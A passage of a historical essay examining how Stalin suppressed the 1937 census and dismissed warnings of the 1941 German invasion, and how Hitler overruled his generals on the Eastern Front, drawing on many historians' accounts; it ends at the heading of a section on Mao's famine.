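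In March Kurman, by then in charge of the office's current population statistics, divided the gap into parts. Wheatcroft gives his list:

| Kurman's explanation | Millions |
|---|---|
| Kazakhs who had migrated to China | 2 |
| Overcount in the 1926 census | 1.5 |
| Undercount in the 1937 census | 1 |
| Unregistered deaths in 1933 | 1 |
| Unregistered deaths in other years | 1–1.5 |
| Unregistered people in the NKVD system | 1–1.5 |
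| Total | 7.5–8.5 |

Kurman's list adds up, but some of it is doubtful. Later demographers put the 1937 undercount at 0.7 to 0.8 million. One of them, Sergei Maksudov, estimated that 1.3 million people died in Kazakhstan and Central Asia, so some of those Kurman counted as migrants may have died.

### What the count could show

Most of the people who died in the purges, Kraval among them, were still alive when the census was taken in January 1937, because the mass killings came later that year and in 1938. The count could reflect the famine, the deportations and earlier deaths in the camps. Corley (1994), in *Believers' Responses to the 1937 and 1939 Soviet Censuses*, makes a common error in writing that the census made the deaths of millions in the purges painfully clear.

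Even the famine's death toll is hard to derive from the census total, because a census shows only the difference between births and deaths. If a baby was born in a Ukrainian village in March 1933 and died in May, and no registrar recorded either event, the 1937 population is the same whether or not a historian counts the child. A historian who assumes many such births therefore has to add an equal number of deaths.

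Registrars recorded 2.7 million more deaths in 1933 than in 1932. Kurman's explanation of the gap implied about 3.5 million famine deaths in all. In 1990 the demographers Evgeny Andreev, Leonid Darskii and Tatyana Kharkova estimated more than 7 million in 1933 alone, because they believed registrars had missed many births and infant deaths that year. Wheatcroft objected that births really had fallen, noting that doctors in Moscow and Leningrad recorded about 222,000 abortions in 1932 against 129,000 births. He argued for a smaller correction spread over more years, but still estimated 6 to 7 million deaths for 1931–33, so the two sides now disagree more about the reliability of the records than about the scale of the famine.

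### The annulment and the arrests

A commission that included the head of the NKVD in Moscow province investigated the census, and Kraval lost his post in late May 1937. On 25 September the government annulled the count. The next day *Pravda* printed a communiqué, quoted in von Geldern's *The Lost Census*, alleging "crude violations of the principles of statistical science". A firing squad shot Kraval the same day, according to statmuseum.ru's *Censuses on the brink of the War*. A court sent Kurman to the camps. Von Geldern also writes that officials had expected 186.4 million people and found an increase of only 7.2 million, which does not fit Kraval's report of 15 million.

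Kraval's successor, Ivan Vermenichev, purged the statistical office until the police arrested him too, in December. The state executed three successive heads of the office during these years, as well as leading agricultural scientists.

The answers about religion were also unwelcome. Stalin had apparently added the question himself, and on census day *Pravda* predicted that the number of believers would be "very insignificant". But according to Corley, 55.3 million people, or 56 per cent of those aged 16 and over, called themselves believers, despite rumours that the state would tax or deport them. Kraval blamed poor anti-religious propaganda. Volkov (1997), in *Как стало кривым зеркало общества*, thinks the census angered Stalin because it disproved his claims that the population grows rapidly under socialism and that the party was rooting out religion.

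### The census of 1939

The government held a new census on 17 January 1939 and dropped the question on religion. Ivan Sautin, a party college teacher who had become head of the office, reported the first results in February and put the total at 167.3 million. On 10 March Stalin told the party congress that the population was 170 million, although his statisticians had not yet agreed on a total. *The Soviet Population and the Censuses of 1937 and 1939* (Davies, Harrison, Khlevniuk and colleagues, 2018) reports that they circulated a draft on 13 March and signed the final version on 21 March. The official figure was 170,557,093.

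Tolts explains in *The Results of the 1939 Soviet Census* that officials reached the 1939 total in two steps. They added people from control forms, which enumerators had filled in to check for omissions, and then raised the result by 1 per cent for a supposed undercount. Without the 1 per cent, the total is 168.9 million. Without the control forms as well, it is about 167.6 million, which Volkov considered the true count. If Volkov was right, the country had still not reached the 168 million that Stalin had announced five years earlier.

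The office also moved 758,743 census forms to Ukraine and Kazakhstan to hide population losses there. Tolts concluded that the forms belonged to prisoners in Russian camps, and other specialists have accepted this. The additions were large enough to change which ethnic group appeared larger in Kazakhstan. Officially, Russians outnumbered Kazakhs there by 40.0 to 37.8 per cent, but Kazakhs were still the larger group in Tolts's corrected figures.

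Scholars disagree about the quality of the count. The historian Robert Conquest called the 1939 results "totally worthless". Maksudov, in *Некоторые проблемы оценки потерь населения в годы коллективизации*, argues that hundreds of thousands of enumerators worked diligently, and his own estimate is 168.6 million. Tolts replies that the instructions allowed enumerators to count some people twice.

### Did Stalin disbelieve the figure?

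Scholars explain the suppression differently. Merridale thinks the main cause was the evidence of famine deaths. Tolts emphasises Stalin's statements, since the census would have exposed his 1934 figure and his boast in December 1935 of a natural increase of "about 3 million". Davies and colleagues describe a conflict between the statisticians' expertise and the authority of leaders who treated a growing population as proof of their success. Wheatcroft, who co-wrote that account, had argued in 2000 that the government shot Kraval mainly for supplying inaccurate figures in earlier years. He observed that in 1932–33 a statistician ran less risk by reporting bad news in secret than by concealing it from the state.

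Stalin may well have doubted the count at first. In a 1935 decree he had already blamed enemies in the registry offices, and in early 1937 the NKVD sent Molotov rival estimates with a higher natural increase. Stalin then ordered an expensive second census, although he could have invented a total.

The 1939 census is also the best evidence that disbelief was not Stalin's only reason for suppressing the 1937 count. Andreev, Darskii and Kharkova estimate that births exceeded deaths by 5.4 to 6.0 million in 1937 and 1938. Subtracting this from Volkov's 167.6 million for 1939 gives 161.6 to 162.2 million for January 1937, a range that includes the 162.0 million Kraval had reported. Even Maksudov's higher figure for 1939 gives at most 163.2 million. By the spring of 1939 Stalin had good reason to think Kraval's count roughly right, yet he kept it secret and announced an inflated total for the new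 census. In 1946 he similarly said that 7 million Soviet people had died in the war, although the Red Army alone had lost more than 8.6 million.

Kraval's total reached Stalin undistorted, so distortion cannot explain the annulment of the census. Stalin probably doubted the exact figure, but he knew about the famine and had reason to hide the count whether or not he believed it. The census is therefore a case of suppressed information, though disbelief may have played a part.

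### What the secrecy cost

Suppressing the census deprived the rest of the government of facts that Stalin already had. When district authorities in Moscow asked for the results in 1937, the head of the city's statistical bureau followed the advice of an aide to Nikita Khrushchev and withheld the answers on religion. The statisticians had planned more than a million tables in about a hundred volumes, but Zhiromskaya and colleagues found only a few dozen tables. Tolts points out that false local totals could hardly help officials who had to distribute rationed food.

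The executions also led later statisticians to distort their figures. Volkov writes that Kraval's successors learned that contradicting the leaders could get them killed, and that Soviet censuses had to demonstrate success from then on. In 1967 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev announced that life expectancy had reached 70 years. Life expectancy was falling, and the usual two-year tables gave 69.3 or 69.4. The statistical office published a four-year average of 69.50, which rounds up to 70. When infant mortality rose in the 1970s, the office stopped publishing the rate.

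Tolts first learned the 1937 census total privately from Volkov, who worked in the statistical system, while the system's leaders still denied that anything from the census had survived. Soviet journals published the surviving results in 1990, after Mikhail Gorbachev relaxed censorship.

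## Stalin and the warnings of a German attack in 1941

Before the German invasion of 1941, Stalin's intelligence services gave him dozens of reports about a possible attack, some accurate and some false, and he refused to believe that one was coming that summer. Steury (2006), in a review of David Murphy's book *What Stalin Knew*, cites a count of 87 separate, credible warnings. Germany and the Soviet Union had signed a non-aggression pact in August 1939, and Stalin was supplying Germany with grain and oil in return for machinery and weapons. On 22 June 1941 about three million German soldiers crossed the border. They surrounded hundreds of thousands of Soviet troops and destroyed much of the Soviet air force on the ground.

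### The warnings and their dates

Hitler signed the plan for the invasion on 18 December 1940. Eleven days later General Vasily Tupikov, the Soviet military attaché in Berlin, reported that Hitler had ordered preparations for war and would declare it in March 1941. Mikhail Meltyukhov's *Stalin's Missed Chance* compares this report and a follow-up of 4 January with the plan itself. Tupikov's source, who knew of a secret order but had not seen it, said Germany expected to defeat Britain in the spring and would then be free to act in the east. But Hitler had told his army to be ready to defeat the Soviet Union even before the war with Britain ended, and to finish its preparations by about 15 May. The warning was right that Hitler intended to attack but wrong to suggest that he would defeat Britain first. That error supported Stalin's existing belief that Germany would not attack the Soviet Union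 while it was still fighting Britain.

Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo, got his information from the German embassy there. In May he reported that war might begin at the end of the month. Meltyukhov thinks Sorge unknowingly passed on false stories that Berlin had fed to its own diplomats.

Winston Churchill had expected Hitler to turn east since 1940, according to War History Online. In April 1941 he sent Stalin a short message, which he later printed in his memoirs. He wrote that Germany had begun to move three armoured divisions from Romania to southern Poland and had reversed the order after a coup in Yugoslavia, but he gave no date for an attack. Churchill credited "a trusted agent" to avoid revealing that Britain was reading coded German radio messages.

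On 16 June an urgent message arrived from Soviet agents in Berlin. Pavel Fitin, who ran foreign intelligence for the state security service, wrote in a memoir that it gave 22 June as the date of the attack, according to Espionage History Archive's *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (2015). The message may have been less exact than he remembered. Stephen Kotkin's *When Stalin Faced Hitler* (2017) mentions only reports from spies in Berlin and elsewhere that the German army had completed its preparations. A longer version of his account on the site Weapons and Warfare includes a forecast of 22–25 June among the reports of 16 June.

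The accounts of many other warnings come from Murphy's *What Stalin Knew*, by way of two reviews, one of them the Washington Examiner's *Stalin's Blindness*. The popular sites Military Review and Global Village Space are weaker sources. The Presidential Library's *June (before June 22)*, a Russian list of archive documents, records the border reports.

| Date of report | Who gave the warning | Predicted start | Source |
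|---|---|---|---|
| 29 December 1940 | Tupikov, Berlin | March 1941 | Meltyukhov |
| 28 February 1941 | Rudolf von Scheliha, a German diplomat spying for Moscow | 20 May | review of *What Stalin Knew* |
| 26 March | Soviet mission in Bucharest | in two or three months | Washington Examiner |
| 10 April | State security, on Hitler's talk with Prince Paul of Yugoslavia | late June | Global Village Space |
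| 17 April | Informant in Prague | second half of June | review of *What Stalin Knew* |
| April | Churchill | none | Churchill's memoirs |
| 19 May | Agent "Costa" | early July | Military Review |
| 21 May | Sorge, Tokyo | perhaps the end of May | Military Review |
| 5 June | Lavrentiy Beria, on troops at the border | none | Presidential Library |
| 16 June | Agents in Berlin | 22 June | Espionage History Archive |
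| 20 June | Sorge, Tokyo | none, but war "inevitable" | Weapons and Warfare |
| 21 June | Gerhard Kegel, a spy in the German embassy in Moscow | that night | Kotkin |
| 21 June | German deserter | within a few hours | Kotkin |

By 21 June, at least 14 of the invasion dates that agents had reported had passed. Only two forecasts, 21–22 June and 22–25 June, remained, and if the Germans waited much longer they would not have time to win before winter. The archivist Kirill Anderson, interviewed in *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, says that Soviet intelligence agencies sometimes contradicted each other.

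Scheliha's forecast of an attack on 20 May was close to the date in Hitler's plan, and Hitler later postponed the attack. A missed date therefore did not prove that the source was wrong, but Stalin had no way to tell a postponed attack from a false alarm.

### Golikov's labels and Stalin's notes

Ivan Proskurov, who headed military intelligence from 1939, insisted on telling Stalin the truth, and Stalin dismissed him in July 1940. His successor, Filipp Golikov, rejected warnings of an invasion as British or German disinformation, according to HistoryNet. He also withheld some reports and altered others to fit Stalin's belief that Hitler would defeat Britain first.

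Golikov's count of the German army was also misleading. In June he estimated that Germany had 120 to 122 divisions facing the Soviet Union and 122 to 126 facing Britain, out of about 285. On these figures, Germany did not appear to have committed itself to an attack in the east. In fact, around 200 divisions were on the Soviet border, 154 of them German and the rest from Germany's allies. Fear of Stalin may not fully explain the error. Meltyukhov shows that Soviet estimates of German strength had been too high for years. In late 1938 military intelligence estimated that Germany had 7,300 tanks, but Germany had only 3,474 when the war began eight months later. An honest overestimate of the whole German army would have made the force in the east look like a smaller part of it.

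The state security service was a separate organisation, and its reports reached Stalin in a blunter form. He received so many that he had to decide for himself what to believe. On the Prague report he wrote "English provocation!" On another report of German preparations he wrote that it was disinformation and that the officer responsible could send it to his mother, adding an obscenity. Kotkin reproduces that page in his biography of Stalin and discussed it in an interview with the Hoover Institution (2018). Historians usually date the note to mid-June, so it probably refers to the Berlin message. Stalin also summoned Fitin and his minister on 17 June to explain that message.

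### What the purges taught

Stalin had many of his best foreign intelligence officers shot in the terror of the late 1930s, including Yan Berzin, who had headed military intelligence for about a decade. Haslam (2000) points out in *Stalin and the German invasion of Russia 1941* that, as a result, Moscow had no contact with its agents in London throughout 1940. The purges therefore reduced the information reaching Stalin as well as his officials' willingness to report it honestly.

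In June 1941, Proskurov's dismissal and the deaths of earlier chiefs gave Golikov reason to think that agreement was safer. Stalin's police shot Proskurov that October, after Germany had attacked. Golikov prospered under Stalin, whereas Fitin, whose agents had been right, fell into disgrace after the war. Diplomats were cautious too. Ivan Maisky, the ambassador in London, had received British intelligence on the German build-up, yet on 21 June he reported that he still thought an attack unlikely. When Vladimir Dekanozov, the ambassador in Berlin, finally warned of an invasion after months of equivocation, Stalin remarked that he was "not such a smart fellow".

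Stalin executed thousands of army officers, including many top commanders. Haslam writes that Stalin wiped out two-thirds of the officer corps, which can be true only of the highest ranks. By 1941, 85 per cent of officers were 35 or younger, and one in eight had no military education. Meltyukhov thinks the harm to the army's competence is unproven. He attributes much of the shortage of trained officers to the army's rapid growth, and notes that higher military education was more common among the newly promoted senior commanders than among those the police had arrested. But he agrees that the purges taught commanders not to take bold initiatives on political questions.

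General Georgy Zhukov, the chief of the General Staff, recalled that anyone who told Stalin plainly that he was wrong might be taken "to have coffee with Beria", the head of the secret police. Dmitry Pavlov, who commanded the troops in Belarus, was overheard saying on the telephone, "Those at the top know better than us." On the evening of 21 June he was at the theatre in Minsk when officers told him that the Germans were removing their barbed wire, and he stayed for the rest of the show.

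### Why Stalin had some reason to doubt

Germany had lost the First World War fighting on two fronts, and Stalin assumed that Hitler would not attack him before defeating Britain. He also knew that Germany was short of raw materials and thought it would not risk losing Soviet deliveries. In both cases he underestimated Hitler's willingness to gamble. He also counted Britain as a second front, although it had no army on the continent.

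Stalin distrusted British warnings because Britain, fighting almost alone, had an obvious interest in drawing the Soviet Union into the war. But that interest did not make the warnings false, and German, Czech and Romanian sources were reporting similar things.

Germany was also deceiving Stalin. It could not hide its troops, so it spread false explanations for them. It first claimed that the troops were going to attack British positions in the Middle East, and later that Hitler would use them to extort territory. Joseph Goebbels's propaganda ministry spread a rumour that Hitler would demand a 99-year lease on Ukraine. Stalin had made similar demands on Finland in 1939. Many British officials believed the extortion story too, even after reading decoded German war orders. Murphy also reprints two secret letters in which Hitler assures Stalin that the troops are in the east to escape British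 bombing, though some historians may doubt their authenticity. According to The New York Sun's *Stalin's Bad Days*, Stalin claimed to have "other sources", and Murphy speculates that he meant private assurances from Hitler.

The story that Germany was massing troops to back up demands made most of the warnings useless as evidence of an invasion. If Stalin thought blackmail four times as likely as invasion, reports of massed troops would not have changed those odds, however many he read, because Germany would have massed troops on the border in either case.

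He also feared causing the war. Russia's mobilization in 1914 had led Germany to declare war, and Stalin thought that German generals who wanted a war were looking for an excuse to force Hitler into one. He therefore let German aircraft photograph Soviet territory and kept his own planes at least six miles from the border. On 20 June the head of the port of Riga reported that all 25 German ships there were preparing to leave before they had finished loading or unloading. Stalin let them go because Hitler might treat detaining them as a reason for war.

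### The evening of 21 June

By 21 June 1941, Stalin had some doubts about dismissing the warnings. That afternoon he ordered Moscow's air defences to 75 per cent of full readiness. In the evening Zhukov reported that a German deserter had warned of an invasion within hours, and Stalin called him to the Kremlin with Semyon Timoshenko, the defence minister. Stalin asked whether German generals had sent the man to provoke a conflict. "We think the defector is telling the truth," Timoshenko answered, and he suggested a high alert. At about 10:20 p.m. he and Zhukov left with an order that Stalin had approved.

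In the directive sent to the border military districts on the night of 21–22 June, Timoshenko and Zhukov warned that a surprise attack was possible on 22 or 23 June. Troops were to occupy their firing positions secretly and disperse and camouflage their aircraft before dawn, but they were to avoid any provocation and take no further measures. Kotkin calls this an order for full-scale mobilization, but the text he quotes orders only an alert. Most front-line units never received the directive, partly because German saboteurs had cut their communications.

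When the attack began, Stalin still blamed rogue German generals. He refused to order a counter-attack until he heard officially from Berlin, according to Warfare History Network, and the declaration of war arrived four hours later.

### The historians' explanations

Barton Whaley, in *Codeword Barbarossa* (1973), argued that German deception gave Stalin a clear, plausible but wrong explanation for the German troops on his border, as well as hiding true warnings among false ones. Whaley had little access to Soviet documents, but those published since largely support him. They show that the reports Stalin received predicted both war and blackmail. But German deception cannot explain why Stalin still doubted after the shooting started, or why Golikov altered reports.

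In *Grand Delusion* (1999), Gabriel Gorodetsky portrays Stalin as a rational statesman who reasoned from Germany's interests and feared Britain too much. In Pons, Gorodetsky and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable XX-30*, he adds that Stalin was preparing for a peace conference he expected by 1942. Stalin's efforts to avoid war fit this view. In a report reproduced by RHGA, a Russian academy, the German ambassador, Friedrich von der Schulenburg, told Berlin he was firmly convinced that Stalin wanted to avoid a conflict. Haslam replies that a level-headed ruler would not have destroyed his own intelligence service and high command while Hitler was preparing for war. Haslam's argument is stronger because, although much of Stalin's reasoning was sound, he had made it dangerous for anyone to correct him.

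Murphy blames Stalin himself, and Steury agrees that his intelligence services served him well. Stalin's handwritten notes are strong evidence for this. But Meltyukhov warns that Russian editors have mostly published reports that later events confirmed, which makes the services look more accurate than they were. Even some famous warnings, such as the one of 29 December, contained serious errors. Steury thinks Murphy counts too many reports as warnings, such as those of German troop movements in July 1940, which may have had nothing to do with an invasion.

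Cynthia Roberts, also in the 2019 roundtable, argues that Stalin was fearful and reactive and failed to identify the threat. His nervousness over the Riga ships and his late alert support her view, though much of the evidence for his state of mind comes from memoirs. The former Soviet officer who writes as Viktor Suvorov claims that Stalin was about to attack Germany first. Meltyukhov accepts that Stalin planned an offensive but calls his dating of it a working hypothesis. Myakota and Kudryashov (2025) find that the General Staff's plans that spring were drafts the government never turned into orders. Even a planned offensive would not explain Stalin's disbelief in the warnings, because it would have given him more reason to worry about a German attack.

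### What an adviser would have had to show

The main failure was that Stalin did not believe the warnings. Nobody in Moscow had the text of Hitler's plan, and Golikov distorted intelligence reports, but enough accurate ones got past him for Stalin to have acted on them. Even when Stalin half believed the warnings, his fear of provoking Germany held him back.

Another report of troops at the border would not have changed Stalin's mind. An adviser needed evidence that was consistent with an invasion but not with a bluff, and the best would have been Hitler's own instruction to defeat the Soviet Union before the war with Britain ended. The adviser also had to explain why so many predicted invasion dates had passed, by tracking each source separately and showing that some forecasts had changed because Hitler had changed his schedule. Churchill could not do this because he was hiding where his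 information came from.

A persuasive adviser might also have avoided arguing about Hitler's intentions by proposing precautions that had little downside whether or not Germany attacked, such as camouflaging airfields and dispersing aircraft. Stalin had recently agreed to start camouflaging airfields, and on the evening before the invasion he accepted secret preparations after Timoshenko and Zhukov pressed him. If he had given that order a week earlier, the troops would have had time to carry it out.

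## Hitler and his generals on the Eastern Front

Adolf Hitler expected to defeat the Soviet Union in a single summer, and his army's general staff thought it would take even less time. During the campaign he overruled his generals on several major decisions, and those who survived the war blamed him for the defeat. They had a good case about Stalingrad in 1942, but in 1941 Hitler and his generals mostly made the same mistakes, and he may have been right in two of their disputes.

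### The advisers

Two staffs advised Hitler on the land war. The Army High Command, under Field Marshal Walther von Brauchitsch, ran the fighting in the east, and General Franz Halder, chief of the army general staff, drew up its plans. The Armed Forces High Command, under Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, included General Alfred Jodl's operations staff, which worked directly for Hitler. According to *The World Will Hold Its Breath*, a chapter of an American official history, Hitler left Halder's staff responsible only for the east but kept issuing his strategic directives through Jodl's.

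General Georg Thomas headed the economic office of the armed forces, which worked out how much fuel, rubber and food Germany had. General Eduard Wagner, the army's supply chief, had to get these supplies to the troops. Hermann Göring, head of the air force, and Admiral Erich Raeder, head of the navy, reported directly to Hitler. Göring spoke against the invasion because it would stretch his aircraft across two fronts, and Raeder wanted to defeat Britain first.

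### What they advised before June 1941

The army began planning an invasion before Hitler ordered one, as David Stahel notes in *Operation Barbarossa and Germany's Defeat in the East*. On 21 July 1940 Hitler asked Brauchitsch for a plan, and ten days later he told his commanders that the campaign should take five months. His officers soon gave him shorter estimates. *The German Campaign in Russia* (1955), a U.S. Department of the Army study based on captured records and papers by former German generals, describes the plan that General Erich Marcks wrote for Halder in August. Marcks thought the campaign would take 9 to 17 weeks. In December the chiefs of staff of the armies and army groups agreed on no more than 10 weeks. Megargee's *Rejecting Catastrophe* puts the general staff's later estimate at 11 to 14 weeks, which included a three-week pause for supplies.

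| Who made the forecast | Time to defeat the Soviet Union | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hitler, July 1940 | 5 months | Department of the Army |
| Marcks, August 1940 | 9–17 weeks | Department of the Army |
| German chiefs of staff, December 1940 | 8–10 weeks at most | Department of the Army |
| German general staff, before the invasion | 11–14 weeks | Megargee |
| British ambassador in Moscow, June 1941 | 3–4 weeks | *The World Will Hold Its Breath* |
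| US War Department planners, June 1941 | 1–3 months | *The World Will Hold Its Breath* |

German intelligence thought the Red Army had 2 million men, but it had more than 5 million. The generals also took Stalin's purges and his army's poor start against Finland as signs that the whole state would collapse after one defeat. Megargee thinks only racism can explain why officers who served one dictatorship expected another to be so weak. British and American officials without Nazi beliefs made the same mistake in their forecasts, which suggests that racism was not the whole explanation.

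A few officers had doubts. General Ernst Köstring, the military attaché in Moscow, told Marcks that taking the city would not decide the war, because the Soviet Union had industry beyond the Urals. In December 1940 General Friedrich Paulus, Halder's deputy, tested the plan in a war game. In the last phase, if the Red Army kept fighting, the German army was barely strong enough to cover a front that widened as it moved east. Paulus reported this to Halder. A week later the chiefs of staff settled on their estimate of 8 to 10 weeks for the campaign.

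The economic warnings were more specific. Thomas reported in late 1940 that Germany would gain from a long war in the east only if it solved the transport problem and persuaded the civilian population to stay and cooperate. On 28 January 1941 he told a conference called by Halder that the army had about half the tyres it needed and fuel for about two months of combat, according to Weapons and Warfare. Halder wrote in his diary that the purpose of the invasion was "not clear" and that it would not hurt the British, but he went on preparing it.

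Halder's staff had made its colleagues' warnings easy to dismiss by forecasting a quick victory, since the warnings mattered only if the war lasted longer than predicted. Two months of fuel was nearly enough for a campaign of 8 to 10 weeks but far too little for one of a year. Wagner's supply exercises that winter had the same weakness, because the stocks he had to distribute were barely enough for a short campaign.

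Hitler saw the shortages as a reason to attack, though Stalin had expected them to deter Germany. Two days before the invasion, Thomas (1941) recorded Hitler's reasoning in *Memorandum on Hitler's "new conception" that resources that cannot be efficiently developed*, as the armaments minister Fritz Todt had explained it to him. Hitler held that Germany could not make everything it lacked, and that "what one does not have, but needs, one must conquer". Thomas added that his own solution had always been to build up reserves and secure deliveries through economic alliances.

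### Turning south to Kiev, August 1941

On 3 July, eleven days after the invasion began, Halder wrote that it was probably no exaggeration to say the campaign had been won. On 11 August he admitted that he had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360.

He still wanted to finish the war that year by attacking Moscow. In a memorandum of 18 August he told Hitler that the Soviet command was massing its forces in front of the capital, so an attack there would destroy them. He argued that the offensive would need September and October, the last months of usable weather, and had to take priority over every other operation. Jodl's staff had recommended much the same on 10 August, and the field commanders Fedor von Bock, Gerd von Rundstedt and Heinz Guderian agreed.

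Hitler refused to make Moscow the priority, calling it "only a geographical term", as Stahel recounts in *Kiev 1941*. His reasons were mainly economic. He wanted to take the grain and coal of Ukraine, cut the Soviet Union off from its oil in the Caucasus, and capture the Crimea, from which Soviet aircraft could bomb Germany's oil supply in Romania. He also had military reasons. The armies in the centre had advanced far ahead of their neighbours and had a large Soviet force on their southern flank, and he argued that the autumn rains reached southern Russia a month before Moscow.

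Guderian's tanks turned south on 25 August. Within a month the Germans had surrounded the Soviet armies east of Kiev and taken about 665,000 prisoners. Georgy Zhukov and other Soviet generals had been warning Stalin since late July to withdraw from Kiev, but he refused until it was too late. Stahel thinks this refusal contributed more to the German victory than German strength did. Hitler had also overruled his generals about this battle, and his decision succeeded largely because of Stalin's mistake.

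The case against Hitler is that his detour delayed the attack on Moscow, which began on 30 September. Rain turned the roads to mud on 7 October. The Department of the Army says the Germans lost "six precious weeks". Halder had promised in his memorandum to attack at the beginning of September, so by his timetable the delay was about four weeks. The detour also wore out Guderian's tanks, which had to drive 400 miles before rejoining the forces in the centre.

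But an attack on Moscow in early September would have left the Soviet armies at Kiev intact on the German flank, and taking the city might not have ended the war. On 2 October Thomas reported that Soviet industry would not necessarily collapse even if Germany took Moscow and Leningrad before winter. Stahel argues that the invasion had already failed by the middle of August, because the tank divisions were worn out and the Red Army was still fighting. If he is right, neither Hitler's plan nor Halder's could have won the war.

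The victory reduced the weight given to professional advice. Wagner wrote on 5 October that Hitler's military judgement constantly astounded him and that Hitler had so far "always acted correctly".

### The order to stand fast, December 1941

In November it was Halder who ignored his experts. On 7 November Hitler admitted to Brauchitsch that Germany could not reach its farthest objectives that year. On the same day Halder sent out a map for a conference at Orsha, in Belarus, and even the smallest advance it showed ended at least 250 kilometres beyond Moscow. The army's best infantry was exhausted. The average infantry division was at 65 per cent of full strength, and the average armoured division at 35 per cent.

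At the conference on 13 November, the chiefs of staff from the northern and southern fronts wanted to stop and dig in. The officers from the central front thought they could try for Moscow but nothing more. When their supply chief, Otto Eckstein, explained how precarious the supply situation was, Halder clapped him on the back, told him he was right to be anxious and said that war takes "a little luck". Halder gave up the objectives on his map but insisted on the attack. It stalled in early December, while the army's winter clothing was still in depots in Poland.

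The Red Army then counter-attacked. Senior field commanders feared encirclement and asked permission to pull back. Hitler pointed out that they had prepared no positions in the rear, and that without fuel, vehicles and horses they would have to abandon their heavy weapons. He allowed a few local withdrawals and ordered everyone else to hold. On 19 December he dismissed Brauchitsch and took command of the army himself.

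The front barely held. Many former generals later condemned the order as inflexible, but Megargee thinks it probably saved the armies in the centre. Stalin helped again by spreading his offensive along the whole front instead of concentrating it. Hitler also had a practical argument about fuel and shelter, which none of the commanders could answer well. This success caused trouble later, because Hitler now had two examples of being right when his generals were wrong.

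### Splitting the offensive of 1942

In 1942 Hitler aimed to capture the oil of the Caucasus. Thomas had told him in 1940 that Germany could not exploit its conquests without it, so the goal itself came from expert advice. The plan of April 1942 called for German forces to secure the area around Stalingrad, on the Volga, before driving south to the oil fields.

The advance began on 28 June and covered ground quickly, but it took far fewer prisoners than the battles of 1941. Hitler took this to mean that the Red Army was nearly finished. On 23 July he ordered one army group to take Stalingrad while another conquered the Caucasus, which drew them hundreds of kilometres apart. Halder complained in his diary that day that Hitler's habit of underrating the enemy was becoming grotesque and dangerous.

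Halder was right about this order. The southern group captured the smaller oil fields at Maikop, which the Soviets had wrecked, but never reached the large ones at Grozny and Baku. The other group became stuck in street fighting in Stalingrad, with weaker Romanian, Hungarian and Italian armies guarding its long flank on the Don. But Halder's diary is imperfect evidence, because he edited it heavily after the war. Eight months before this order, his own map for the Orsha conference included both Stalingrad and Maikop among the objectives for the winter of 1941.

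Hitler quarrelled with Halder all summer and dismissed him on 24 September. According to Halder's diary, Hitler told him that the general staff needed educating in fanatical faith. Hitler replaced him with Kurt Zeitzler, a younger and more energetic general. Two months later Zeitzler was also giving Hitler advice he did not want.

### Refusing a breakout from Stalingrad

On 19 November 1942 the Red Army attacked the weak flanks on either side of Stalingrad, and within four days it had surrounded about a quarter of a million men. Paulus, who commanded the Sixth Army there, asked for freedom to break out to the south-west. His superior, Maximilian von Weichs, supported him and reported that aircraft could not supply such a large force. Zeitzler agreed, and so did Wolfram von Richthofen, whose air fleet would have to fly in the supplies, but Hitler ordered Paulus to stay.

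Hitler had some grounds for keeping the army at Stalingrad. The previous winter, the air force had supplied about 100,000 surrounded men at Demyansk, south of Leningrad, until other troops reached them, and Göring assured him that it could do so again. Field Marshal Erich von Manstein, whom Hitler had sent to take over the sector, advised on 24 November that a breakout was the safest course but could wait if enough fuel and ammunition arrived by air. Hitler also had his reputation to protect, since he had told the German public in the autumn that nobody would ever move the army from Stalingrad.

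The Sixth Army at Stalingrad needed at least 500 tons of supplies a day but received little more than 100 on average. In December 1942 Manstein's relief force came within about 50 kilometres. Hitler would not let Paulus give up the city to meet it, and by then Paulus had too little fuel to travel that far. The last of the army surrendered on 2 February 1943, and about 90,000 men went into captivity.

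In November 1942, the officers responsible for the army and the aircraft told Hitler that an airlift to the Sixth Army at Stalingrad would fail, and they supported this with tonnage figures he could have checked. Their messages survive, so the case does not depend on memoirs. Hitler rejected their advice, though Göring's false assurance made it easier to reject. By tying down Soviet troops, the Sixth Army did help German forces escape from the Caucasus in January 1943, but that was not why Hitler had refused a breakout in November.

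### The generals' version

Many of these generals wrote accounts after the war, including Manstein, who called his memoirs *Lost Victories*. Halder spent more than a decade working for the US Army's historical programme, directing other former German officers who wrote studies of their campaigns. The American study of 1955 lists his papers among its sources, and its chapters on August 1941 closely follow his side of the argument.

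A Times Higher Education review of *Enemy in the East*, by the German historian Rolf-Dieter Müller, says that Halder's testimony helped shift all responsibility for key military decisions onto Hitler. American and British readers were receptive during the Cold War, when they wanted to know how to fight the Red Army, and Stahel thinks much of this literature went unchallenged. He treats the memoirs as tainted and relies on war diaries, reports and orders where he can.

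According to Publishers Weekly, Megargee's *Inside Hitler's High Command* (2000) presents Hitler as the scapegoat for a deeply flawed group of senior officers. Megargee argues that Hitler's interference after 1941 did harm, though less than the generals said.

The generals began revising their account of what they had forecast while the war was still going on. On 24 October 1941, less than three weeks after predicting the "last great collapse" of the Soviet Union, Wagner wrote that everyone had known since the end of 1940 that the war would be long and hard. In November Halder said that the army could not completely destroy the enemy in 1941, and added, "Naturally we knew that from the start." Both men may have believed what they said. But a historian who had only their later accounts would conclude that they had warned Hitler, when their forecasts had encouraged him.

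### Where nobody objected

On 30 March 1941 Hitler told the senior commanders of the invasion that it would be a war of extermination, in which the usual rules did not apply. Megargee finds no hint of resistance to the speech in any source from the time. Three days earlier, Brauchitsch had told the commanders that they had to see the war as a struggle of one race against another. Most of the generals regarded the Soviet state as a Jewish and communist threat and its people as inferior, so they had no contrary advice to give.

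The generals could have objected on military grounds alone. In its survey of October 1940, the general staff had counted on discontent in Ukraine, the Crimea and the Caucasus to weaken the Soviet Union. Thomas had held that Germany could profit from a long war only if the population cooperated. A policy of killing and starving those people was bound to destroy both advantages. The army accepted it partly because it could not bring enough food forward and planned to take what it needed from the country. *German general's diary reveals Hitler's plans for Russia* (2009) quotes Halder's diary for 8 July 1941, which records that Hitler intended to get rid of the populations of Moscow and Leningrad so that Germany would not have to feed them over the winter.

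In parts of the Soviet Union, people had welcomed the Germans as liberators from Stalin. By the spring of 1942, the occupiers had killed millions of Soviet citizens through shooting, starvation and neglect. Partisans were attacking roads and railways behind the front as early as September 1941, and the German army had to divert troops from the fighting to guard its supplies.

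## Mao and the famine of the Great Leap Forward

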